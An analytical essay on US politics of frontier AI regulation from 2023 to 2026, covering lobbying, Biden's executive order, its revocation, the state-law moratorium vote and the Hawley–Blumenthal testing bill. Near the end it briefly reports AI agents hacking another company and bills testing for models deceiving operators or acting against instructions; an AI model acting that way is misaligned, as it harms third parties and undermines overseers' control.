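Some of the strongest opposition came from venture capitalists. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay in June 2023 called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which had the support of both Baptists who sincerely thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers who profited from the ban. In his view, the people warning of catastrophe were the Baptists, and the chief executives asking for licences were bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from competitors.

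The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but Andreessen had a motive too, because his firm invests in companies that would compete with the leading AI companies. The comparison also doesn't show whether a particular rule is a good idea. Prohibition was a bad policy, but a rule against selling poisonous alcohol would have been sensible even if bootleggers had supported it. The better response to Andreessen was to exempt small companies, as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have done in 2024.

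Companies that publish their models' weights objected more specifically to laws that would hold developers responsible for what users did with modified copies. The companies can't control copies that people have downloaded, so such a law could end the release of open models even without banning it.

Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, when Meta released its largest one up to then. He said they let more people check and improve the technology and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because weights are fairly easy to steal. But if foreign spies can easily steal a dangerous model, a government might also want to make its developer protect the weights better, as Romney's bill would have done.

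Meta signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Developers of open models could support a government body that studied AI, as long as it couldn't stop them from publishing their models.

### Two groups of critics

Safety organizations wanted Congress to go further than the companies did. The Center for AI Policy supported Romney's bill, and in April 2024 it had published its own model law, which would require developers of the most dangerous systems to get a permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed Romney's bill, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The group had spent the summer and autumn gathering signatures from companies for the AISI bill, which was much weaker but, unlike Romney's, had a chance of passing. Many of the same companies had reason to dislike Romney's bill, but supporting both bills was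 a normal way to lobby.

Civil-rights groups and unions also wanted binding rules, but mostly on other subjects. According to Truthout, advocacy groups worked on issues including facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, discrimination by algorithms, deepfakes and election integrity. The NAACP lobbied on AI in housing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in 2025. Even strict rules against discrimination would not have required a frontier developer to test whether its model helped people build weapons.

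These groups had fewer lobbyists than industry did. Public Citizen counted 12 labour organizations with 79 lobbyists in 2023, against 99 technology companies and groups with 699. Of the 50 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 45 represented corporate interests. The other five were two hospitals, the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), AARP (which represents older people) and the National Fair Housing Alliance. These groups also spent less. In 2025 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights spent $1.8 million on lobbying of all kinds, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million.

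The two groups could have worked together on some things. When Lenhart added the Blumenthal-Hawley framework to IDDP's list, she wrote that she was "really excited" by the proposal to give researchers the data they need to evaluate models. This would have helped those studying racial bias as much as those studying biological weapons. The framework covered consumer rights as well as licences, so it might have been the basis for a wider alliance if the senators had turned it into a bill.

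### Did a small network put catastrophic risk on the agenda?

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI catastrophe one of the most important problems. Many people in Washington took the investigation as an explanation of why senators were suddenly talking about extinction.

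Bordelon argued that this network pushed policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) covered the story in Fortune four days later and named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

The claims about funding are well supported. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Horizon got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. It is harder to establish what the fellows achieved.

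The reaction on the effective altruists' forum was partly defensive. The post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* complained of implications that the movement was "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". But one commenter thought the links to companies deserved discussion, and cited a complaint from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence by doing so. Bordelon worried that the funders were too alarmed about AI, while Elmore thought they were too careful with the companies building it.

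A small number of people brought catastrophic risk to Congress, with no mass movement behind them. Executives and researchers signed the statement on extinction, and some of them also testified at Blumenthal's hearings and attended the doomsday forum. Most technical subjects reach Congress this way, and somebody has to pay the experts. There were also only a dozen fellows, compared with the 2,210 lobbyists who worked on AI that year. Those numbers somewhat understate the fellows' influence, since a fellow in a senator's office may help write a bill, while lobbyists have to work from outside.

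The claim that catastrophic risk crowded out other concerns is much weaker. Only one of the nine Insight Forums was mainly about catastrophic risk, and most of the AI bills in that Congress did not address it. The leading companies also did not get a licensing law to protect them from competitors. Only five senators backed the network's favorite bill, fewer than would be expected if the network had captured the agenda.

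### The Republican turn

In the summer of 2023 a Republican could support strict AI rules without much difficulty. Graham liked the idea of a licensing agency, Hawley was writing a framework with Blumenthal, and Thune was preparing his certification bill. Biden's executive order in October changed this by making AI regulation part of his record. Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa on 2 December, less than five weeks after Biden signed it.

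The Republican platform of July 2024 made the promise official, calling for the repeal of Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. In its place the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not propose an alternative way to test frontier models. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump the same month and gave his policy on technology start-ups as a main reason.

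Cruz made the case against regulating AI in the Senate. In March 2024, he and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the Clinton administration had helped the internet grow by mostly leaving it alone, and that Biden was making the opposite choice with AI. The early internet is a reasonable precedent for a technology whose harms appear gradually and can be fixed later, but it is a poor guide to the irreversible harms that people worried about frontier AI had in mind.

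Republicans were far from united behind Cruz, and four cosponsored the AISI bill he opposed. After the party's platform came out, however, Republicans who supported new duties on developers risked seeming to defend something their candidate had promised to abolish.

Republican voters and politicians probably leaned against AI regulation already. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, found that Republicans were consistently less supportive of government regulation than Democrats, including on AI safety. The two parties' officials disagreed much less about what effects AI would have. If members of Congress were similar, telling Republicans more about the dangers would not have been enough to win their support, because many already saw the same dangers as Democrats and still didn't want the government to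 deal with them.

Attitudes may also depend on who is in power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), an automated daily survey of Americans, found that average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers. It hypothesizes that people are more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party controls the government. The survey measured support for AI development, not opposition to rules, but the hypothesis would help explain why Republicans wanted to revoke the order so soon after several of them had been willing to regulate.

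Opponents' most persuasive argument was that safety rules could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI to China. Following the rules would take time and money, and Chinese companies would not have to follow them. If the country with the most powerful AI gains a large military advantage, losing the lead might be worse than the accidents the rules would prevent.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule. The reporting that BIS proposed would have taken each company a few hundred hours a year, which could hardly decide a race with China. A 90-day review before every major release might matter if the two countries were only a few months apart. The argument also assumes that China can't steal the weights of American models. If it can, training those models faster mostly helps China get them sooner.

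Republicans also cited China as a reason for regulation when the rules applied to exports, as in the ENFORCE Act. According to the Washington Examiner, effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to see export controls as an important way to limit China's military use of AI. Romney's group seems to have understood the appeal of national security arguments. They called their bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and Hassan's office described it in a press release as dealing "exclusively" with threats to national security.

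### What did the public want?

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 American adults online between 9 and 15 May 2023, finishing the day before Altman's testimony. More than two-thirds said they were concerned about the negative effects of AI, and 61% believed it could threaten civilization. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited these figures when it welcomed Romney's bill in December 2024, without mentioning that they were 19 months old.

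In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,201 adults, conducted between 31 July and 6 August 2023, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults about government regulation of AI and found that 58% worried more that it would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

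That last question is the most useful of these for a legislator because it offered people two sides. But it didn't mention frontier models or what a rule might cost, so it can't show how many people wanted a licence. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 97% of more than 3,100 adults supported regulating AI. That is the highest figure but the least informative, because the question, like Schumer's show of hands, was too broad to separate people who want labels on deepfakes from people who want to ban superintelligence.

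Polls like these measure what people think when asked about a subject. Politicians also care about salience, meaning whether voters think of an issue unprompted or choose a candidate because of it. In the networks' November 2024 exit poll, voters chose the most important issue from democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy, and AI was not an option. A senator therefore had little reason to expect that ignoring those 58% would lose her votes, while a company that disliked her bill would certainly notice it.

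By November 2026 AI had become an election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues report a similar finding from NBC in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that a majority called AI data centres a major factor. The networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so these findings may not be independent.

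The 56% figure is less impressive next to the answers about other issues. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten did so for government corruption and about as many for the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people opposed for reasons unrelated to what a model can do. Earlier in the year, CBS News had found that much of the scepticism about data centres came from their effects on the environment and local resources. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those votes are stronger evidence that voters cared than any poll response, but they concerned data centres rather than the capabilities of AI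 models.

Opinions on AI and data centres are connected, though. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these were the voters who opposed having a data centre nearby. So some of the 56% were probably voting on AI itself. Nobody can tell how many, because voters worried about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about losing control of AI.

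## Does reliance on an executive order show that the coalition was shallow?

Reliance on an executive order is only weak evidence that the coalition was shallow. Presidents issue orders when Congress won't pass a law, but also when Congress would pass a law they like less or is still deciding. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 before any frontier AI bill had failed, so he was not responding to a defeat. Congress's later conduct is better evidence about the coalition. Almost nobody tried to write the order's reporting duties into law in the almost fifteen months before Trump revoked it, even though he had promised to cancel it.

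### Why an order might be a bad sign

A president has good reasons to prefer a law, which can do more than an executive order and is harder to undo. Jon Rogowski, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, said in the Niskanen Center podcast *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023) that presidents would say they prefer a comprehensive law to any order on the same subject. Presidents may also lose support by acting alone. *Unilateral Inaction*, by Reeves and Rogowski, cites recent research finding that the public disapproves of presidents using unilateral power.

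If Biden could have had a law on frontier AI, he would have taken it. He issued an executive order instead, so there must not have been enough votes to pass a law.

A president who expects Congress to pass a law next year can still issue an executive order today, so an order is strong evidence that the votes for a law were missing only if presidents rarely issue one when the votes are there. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that the votes were there or missing. If presidents issue an order 90% of the time when the votes are missing and 20% of the time when they aren't, seeing an order should raise your estimate that they were missing from 50% to 82%. But if presidents with the votes issue an order 70% of the time, your estimate should rise only to 56%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how often presidents act alone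 when Congress is willing to legislate.

### Why a president with the votes might act alone

*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) explains why this could happen often. A president can change policy quickly and leave Congress to respond. To undo the change, Congress has to get a bill through committees and both chambers and then overcome a veto, while the president only has to stop it at one of those points.

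They illustrate this with a simple model, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that 0 means no federal rules for frontier AI and 10 means strict licensing. Current policy is at 1, the median member of Congress wants 4 and the president wants 9. The member whose vote decides whether a veto survives wants 6, so about a third of Congress wants 6 or more. (Moe and Howell treat Congress as a single chamber and leave out the filibuster.)

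If only Congress can change policy, it passes a law at 4, and the president signs it because he prefers 4 to 1. If he can act alone, he moves policy to 6. Most members want to move it to 4, but he vetoes their bill, and the third of Congress that wants 6 or more upholds the veto. He can't move policy to 9, because the member at 6 would then prefer a law at 4, and Congress would have the two-thirds it needs to override him.

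In this example, a majority was ready to pass a law that moved policy in the president's direction, and he issued an order anyway because it gave him more of what he wanted. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) describes a similar case. Congress wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to be an independent commission, but Nixon acted first and used an order to make it an agency that answered to him. His order does not show that Congress had too few votes for environmental regulation.

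The example assumes that an order can do everything a law can, which was not true of AI. In Howell's own version of the model, the courts will overturn a president who moves policy further than his existing legal powers allow. On the scale above, the Defense Production Act (DPA) might have let Biden move policy from 1 to 2, since it allowed him to demand reports from developers but not to require them to get licenses. A law at 4 would still have been better for him. Biden therefore had less reason than Nixon to prefer an order to a law, but he had no reason to wait for a law before issuing the order.

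Moe and Howell also expect members of Congress to judge an order by how it affects their constituents, and seldom by whether it takes power from Congress. Presidents can therefore be boldest on issues that few organized constituents care about. In 2023, a reporting duty that affected at most 15 companies was close to being such an issue.

They call inaction by Congress "the best prediction for most issues most of the time". The lack of a frontier AI law is therefore less informative, and so is the lack of a law overturning Biden's order. In July 2024, no other senator on the Commerce Committee supported Ted Cruz's attempt to block the order. This shows that few Republicans on the committee wanted to fight over the order that summer, but they may still have disliked it.

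### Do presidents act more when Congress is hostile?

Most studies of the period since the Second World War have not found that presidents issue more executive orders when the other party controls a chamber of Congress. That pattern should appear if orders were mainly a way around a Congress that won't cooperate, and Thrower calls it a "common narrative" in Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019). Howell, who looked at orders he judged significant, found fewer under divided government. He argues that this is because a hostile Congress is more likely to retaliate. He also found fewer orders when the majority party in Congress was large, since a large majority can pass laws more easily and a president has less to gain by acting alone.

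Bolton and Thrower (2015) argue in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* that the effect of divided government depends on how well equipped Congress is. A Congress with few staff can't write detailed laws or track what agencies do, so a president from the other party has plenty of room to act. A well-staffed Congress writes tighter laws when it distrusts the president. Committees had slightly more than 300 staff in 1914 and have more than 3,000 now.

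To test this, Bolton and Thrower counted the executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013, excluding ceremonial ones, and compared years of divided and unified government under the same president. They also adjusted for factors such as war and inflation. Divided government was associated with 55% more orders than unified government before 1945, and 10% fewer from 1945 on. The postwar result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) if the second period starts in 1946. The size of the majority party made no significant difference in either period.

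Their theory suggests that Biden's order depended less on the Congress of 2023 than on the earlier Congresses that had passed and renewed the DPA. Those Congresses had given presidents wide discretion to collect information, and the divided Congress of 2023 could not have taken it away over a veto. Congress may also have been less well equipped for AI than for other subjects. Durbin doubted in May 2023 that it had the expertise to respond. If so, it may have resembled the understaffed Congresses before 1945, which presidents found easy to bypass. But Bolton and Thrower measured total spending and staff, not knowledge of particular subjects, so this is a guess.

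Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, ask whether an executive order shows that a president is acting against the wishes of Congress or giving in to them. They built three models that differ in what limits the president, and compared the predictions with orders from 1947 to 2002. To separate important orders from trivial ones, they combined several raters' judgments into one score per order. The model in which political parties limit the president fitted best, wherever they set the cutoff for an important order. A president needs leading legislators to at least tolerate an order, because they could otherwise attach conditions to his budget or hold up his nominees.

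If Chiou and Rothenberg are right, a major order is a sign of some support in Congress. That reverses the inference that relying on an order shows a shallow coalition, at least for the part of Congress whose tolerance the president needed. In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. Schumer and the Senate Democrats clearly accepted Biden's order. House Republicans held a hearing to complain about it, but in March 2024 their leaders agreed to a spending deal with money for AISI, which did much of the testing work the order called for. They seem to have tolerated the order, though that takes much less support than voting for a law.

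Most of these studies are limited because they count only executive orders. Rogowski and his colleague Aaron Kaufman collected about 34,000 presidential directives of many kinds from 1946 to 2020, and estimated that about a fifth were significant. They found that presidents act on their own at least as much when Congress is hostile, but tend to put important decisions in memoranda and other documents that attract less attention. For AI, Biden chose an executive order, the most visible kind of directive, and signed it at a White House ceremony five days after House Republicans had elected a new Speaker. He doesn't seem to have expected much opposition.

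In *Presidents act strategically when deciding how to cast unilateral power*, Bailey and Rottinghaus (2014) come closest to the original inference. They looked at 5,000 orders over 80 years and found that presidents tend to appeal to Congress when its majority party is strong, and to act alone when the majority is weak and divided. The House majority was weak and divided in October 2023, having just spent three weeks without a Speaker. But a weak majority has trouble passing anything, whether or not its members want to regulate AI.

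The research gives no clear rule for interpreting a single order. These studies all examine how presidents behave across hundreds or thousands of directives, and none can show whether Biden would have issued this one if 60 senators had backed him. I think the chance that a president with the votes for a law would still issue an order of this kind is closer to 70% than to 20%, because the order was legally easy to issue and didn't prevent Congress from passing a law.

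### Seven weeks after the framework

When an executive order is a fallback, the sequence of events usually shows it. Howell describes how Clinton restricted smoking in federal buildings in the summer of 1998, days after the Senate gave up on a major tobacco bill. *The Dual Executive*, a book on presidential power, describes a similar case on immigration. Obama urged the House to pass a reform, as the Senate had, and when it didn't, he protected some immigrants from deportation on his own.

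Nothing like this had happened with frontier AI by 30 October 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their licensing framework seven weeks earlier. Schumer had held two of his nine forums, the second just six days before. None of the five main frontier AI bills existed yet, so no committee could have rejected one.

In July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, it said that it was already drafting an executive order and would also pursue bipartisan legislation. At that point there was no licensing framework, and Schumer's forums were only a plan.

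Given the dates, the order can't have been a response to a failed vote, but it could have been a response to an expected one. Biden's staff knew the numbers in both chambers and had just watched the House struggle to choose a Speaker. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020), a conference paper, notes that presidents have often announced that they would act alone if Congress didn't, and that Congress has often then done nothing. The order might therefore be evidence of what the White House expected from Congress, which is different from how many members would have supported a bill if someone had written one.

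When Biden signed the order, he said that Congress still needed to act, and he met Schumer and the other three senators in the working group the next day. Schumer said that there was a limit to what a president could do by order and that the real answer was legislation. Such statements are easy to make, and a president would be unlikely to announce that he had given up on Congress. Biden's specific requests are more revealing. When he issued the order, he called on Congress to pass a data privacy law, and in his State of the Union address in March 2024 he asked it to ban AI voice impersonation. There is no sign that the White House ever sent Congress a draft law on testing or licensing frontier models. Perhaps it thought such a law had no hope of passing, or was content to let Schumer take the lead.

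### Four ways to read the order

There are at least four explanations for why Biden issued an order and Congress passed no law:

- **Missing votes:** too few members wanted to regulate frontier developers, and the White House knew it.
- **First step:** Biden did what he could under existing law while Congress learned enough to write a new one.
- **Relief:** the order made the problem seem less urgent, so Congress stopped trying as hard.
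- **Speed:** the White House and Congress were both working on AI, and the White House finished first.

More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Sponsorship | Floor time | Attempts to codify the order | Reaction to its repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing votes | Few sponsors for new duties, especially Republicans | None, because leaders expect to lose | None, or bills with little support | Little effort to replace it |
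| First step | More sponsors as members learn | Votes late in the Congress or in the next one | Bills from both parties that build on the order | A quick attempt to restore its duties by law |
| Relief | Fewer new bills after October 2023 | None, because the issue seems less urgent | None while the order looks safe | New bills from members who had relied on it |
| Speed | About the same as without the order | Whenever Congress finishes its own work | Only where the two happen to overlap | Members carry on with their existing plans |

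No main frontier AI bill got a vote in either chamber before the Congress ended in January 2025. All four explanations can account for this, so the lack of floor votes doesn't help in choosing between them.

Bill sponsorship is more useful evidence. The relief explanation predicts that members would lose interest after the order, but all five main bills came after it, and members introduced more AI bills of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023. Julia Stoyanovich's impression that the order had no effect on the forum she attended two days later also counts slightly against this explanation. The first-step explanation predicts that support for duties on developers would grow as members learned more, but it did not. Thune's bill, from November 2023, had eight sponsors, and Romney's much stricter one, from December 2024, had five.

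This best fits the explanation that the coalition lacked the votes, but the order itself may have driven some Republican votes away by making AI regulation part of Biden's record. We therefore can't infer from the small number of Republican sponsors in 2024 how many there would have been in October 2023. The coalition could have been deeper before the order than after it.

Rogowski suggests that an order can also help a bill. When Obama raised the minimum wage for federal contractors, he probably hoped to pressure Congress to raise it for everyone. Biden's order similarly helped legislators by giving them provisions they could use in a bill. Romney's group borrowed the order's compute threshold and its checks on foreign cloud customers, but only five senators wanted to use that much of it.

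### Who tried to codify the order?

An order can make a law less likely even when the senators whose votes are needed want some regulation. If policy is at 1 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, and the 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster, wants 2, she would support any bill between 1 and 3 because it would bring policy closer to what she wants. If the order moves policy to 2, she has what she wants and will block any further change. By waiting, the president might have got a law at almost 3 instead of an order at 2.

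This is the best case for relief, and it's quite plausible for a senator who wanted the government to know what companies were building but didn't want it to stop them. But it holds only while she expects the order to last, and hardly anyone could have expected that after Trump won in November 2024. From then on, a senator who wanted policy to stay at 2 had good reason to support a law that would keep it there.

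None of the five main bills simply wrote the reporting duties into law, though doing so would have required very little of anyone. Supporters instead put most of their effort into authorizing AISI, and Romney introduced his bill, which went well beyond reporting, only a month before Trump took office.

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, is a case where an executive order was a first step towards a law. Howell notes that Congress had failed three years in a row to set up a similar programme before Kennedy created the Peace Corps by order in March 1961 and paid for it with discretionary funds. Congress passed a law for it that September. Kennedy had an easier task than Biden, since his party controlled both chambers and a volunteer programme doesn't regulate anyone. Still, Congress took less than seven months to act, and Biden's order was in force for more than twice as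 long.

Members may have had other reasons not to codify the reporting duties. Some Democrats probably expected to win the election and saw no hurry. Others may have thought a reporting law too modest to spend floor time on. *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (Foster, 2019) examines why Congress doesn't act before the president does and get a better deal. House Republicans could have tried this with AI by offering Biden a permanent reporting law in exchange for something they wanted, such as limits on AISI or a national standard that overrode state laws. If their leaders considered such a trade, they didn't make it public. That suggests frontier AI mattered too little to them to bargain over, which is one sense in which a coalition can be shallow.

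Speed is the simplest explanation for why the executive order came when it did. It can't explain why Congress didn't legislate the following year, because Congress took only 50 days to pass a law forcing the sale of TikTok when its leaders wanted one. The best explanation for why Congress put no new duties on developers that year is that it lacked the votes. But in committee, both parties in both chambers supported legislation for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), much as we would expect if the order was a first step toward a law. That legislation failed in the year-end negotiations.

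The repeal should show better than anything that happened in 2024 whether members held back because the order already imposed the duties they wanted or because they had never wanted those duties. Only the first group would have needed to act once the order was gone. But the test is imperfect, because the election that led to the repeal also gave Republicans both chambers, and a bill to restore the duties would have needed the signature of the president who had just revoked them. Counting new bills is not enough either, since some of their sponsors had wanted a law all along. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, introduced a bill on advanced AI in 2025, but they had published their licensing framework before the order existed. A Republican who first sponsored such a bill after the repeal would be much better evidence that members had held back because of the order.

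## What happened after the executive order was revoked?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. No sponsor of the main frontier AI bills of 2023 and 2024 appears to have then tried to write the order's reporting duties into law. Eight months after the revocation, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had wanted regulation before the order existed, introduced a bill to require testing. Much wider support appeared in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company. By early December 2026 several frontier AI bills were pending, some with sponsors from both parties, but none had become law.

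### What ended and what survived

The duty to report large training runs and computing clusters ended immediately. This changed little for the companies, because BIS had never finished the rule that would have made reporting automatic. NIST no longer had instructions to write red-teaming guidance, and the Commerce Department no longer had to propose checks on foreign cloud customers.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. It also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and 60 days to revise two memos on the government's use of AI, but it placed no duties on developers.

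AISI survived the revocation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and working with industry. It kept testing models by agreement with companies. The voluntary part of Biden's system therefore outlasted the compulsory part, although neither had its own statute. Because companies could decline to take part in the testing, an administration that disliked regulation had little reason to close AISI.

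The power to collect information also survived, since it came from the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department could have sent AI developers another survey in February 2025 without any new law. A member of Congress who wanted the reports to resume would have had to make the department use that power.

### Did anyone try to restore the reports?

Such a bill would have been easy to write, because a member could have copied the detailed thresholds and deadlines that BIS had already published. Romney had retired, but Reed, Jerry Moran, King and Hassan were still in the Senate. In its November 2026 survey, Crowell & Moring lists none of them as sponsors of frontier model bills.

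Regular reporting had never started, so members had no working programme to defend. They also had good reason not to spend much time on a bill that Trump would have had to sign, but this is a weaker explanation because members often introduce bills that have no hope of becoming law, and Romney's group had just introduced one.

Even so, Congress's silence in 2025, after the order was revoked, is evidence against the idea that it held back in 2024 because the order had made the problem seem less urgent.

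According to National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders later asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. These included cases of misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The deadline was shorter than any in Biden's order, but compliance was voluntary.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without replacing them with federal rules. Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority.

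Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had cosponsored the AISI bill in 2024, first agreed with Cruz on a shorter moratorium with exceptions, but then offered an amendment to remove the provision. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium was the most lopsided recorded vote on AI regulation in these years, but it wasn't a vote for federal rules on frontier AI. Senators could vote to let states keep regulating AI whether they wanted strict licensing or no federal rules at all. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost. Blackburn argued that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed national ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, neither of which was about frontier models.

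The vote showed that Cruz couldn't get rid of state AI laws without offering something in return. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers later that year, so companies and Republicans who wanted one national standard had more reason to accept some federal requirements in exchange.

### Another executive order

Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025, but failed again. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal authorities to challenge certain state AI laws and raises the possibility of limiting federal funding for states that keep them. The administration also said it would work with Congress on a single national framework. Companies still had to obey the state laws unless a court blocked them.

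Trump's order is a much clearer case of a fallback than Biden's. Trump acted alone only after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 and Congress had then left it out of the defence bill. Biden signed his order before Congress had voted on anything similar. If an executive order is ever good evidence that a coalition lacks votes, Trump's is good evidence that the coalition for overriding state AI laws lacked them in December 2025.

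### Hawley and Blumenthal try again

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025; S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Unlike their 2023 framework, it is a bill, with a threshold, an agency and a penalty, but it drops the framework's licensing requirement.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
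| Overseer | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| Main duty | Register and get a licence | Take part in a testing programme and hand over material on request |
| Grounds for stopping a release | Not stated | Failure to take part or hand over material |
| Penalty | Not stated | At least $1 million a day |
| Publishing model weights | Not addressed | Counts as deployment |
| Lawsuits and consumer rights | Included | Not included |
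| Expiry | Not stated | Testing programme ends after seven years |

The threshold uses the same wording as Biden's order, "integer or floating-point operations". The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

A developer would have to supply its code, training data, model weights and training details whenever the Energy Department needed them for the programme. Under Biden's order, companies had to report who held the weights and how they protected them, but didn't have to hand over the weights. A company that refused to cooperate for a month would owe at least $30 million, while the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act for withholding the reports Biden wanted is $10,000.

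The Energy Department would test models for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and deception of the people running the system. It would use classified tests and testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. These tests would address the dangers that worried Bourgon and Russell much more directly than Romney's bill did. But the definition of loss of control is extremely broad. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", including a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200.

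The bill doesn't set a standard that a model must meet in testing. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the developer could release the model even if the results were alarming, as long as it had taken part in the programme and handed over what the department asked for. The office Romney proposed could have prohibited such a release. The bill also doesn't say whether a developer has to wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model, and it authorizes no money to run them.

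Hawley and Blumenthal left the harder decisions to a later law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, the last of which had been central to their earlier proposal. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

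*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes statements from both senators, neither of which mentions Biden's order. Hawley said Congress must not let AI take priority over national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presented the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks, despite White House warnings that regulation could hurt innovation. But the two senators had been working on AI together since 2023, so the bill was better evidence of their persistence than of wider support.

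S. 2938 went almost six months without a new cosponsor until Blackburn joined in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence as a subcommittee chair to get the Commerce Committee to consider the bill, though industry opposition could still stop it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members and gives the September 2025 referral as the bill's last action.

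Among Republicans, Blackburn's record comes closest to being evidence that the order had held members back. She backed only voluntary standards while it was in force and a compulsory programme once it was gone. But she waited 14 months after the revocation, and she had just spent part of 2025 fighting the moratorium on state laws. That fight explains her change at least as well.

### The summer of 2026

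Congress was already working on AI before that summer. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split over whether to compromise with Republicans or pursue sweeping rules of their own, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.) On 23 July, House members introduced two frontier AI bills, each with sponsors from both parties.

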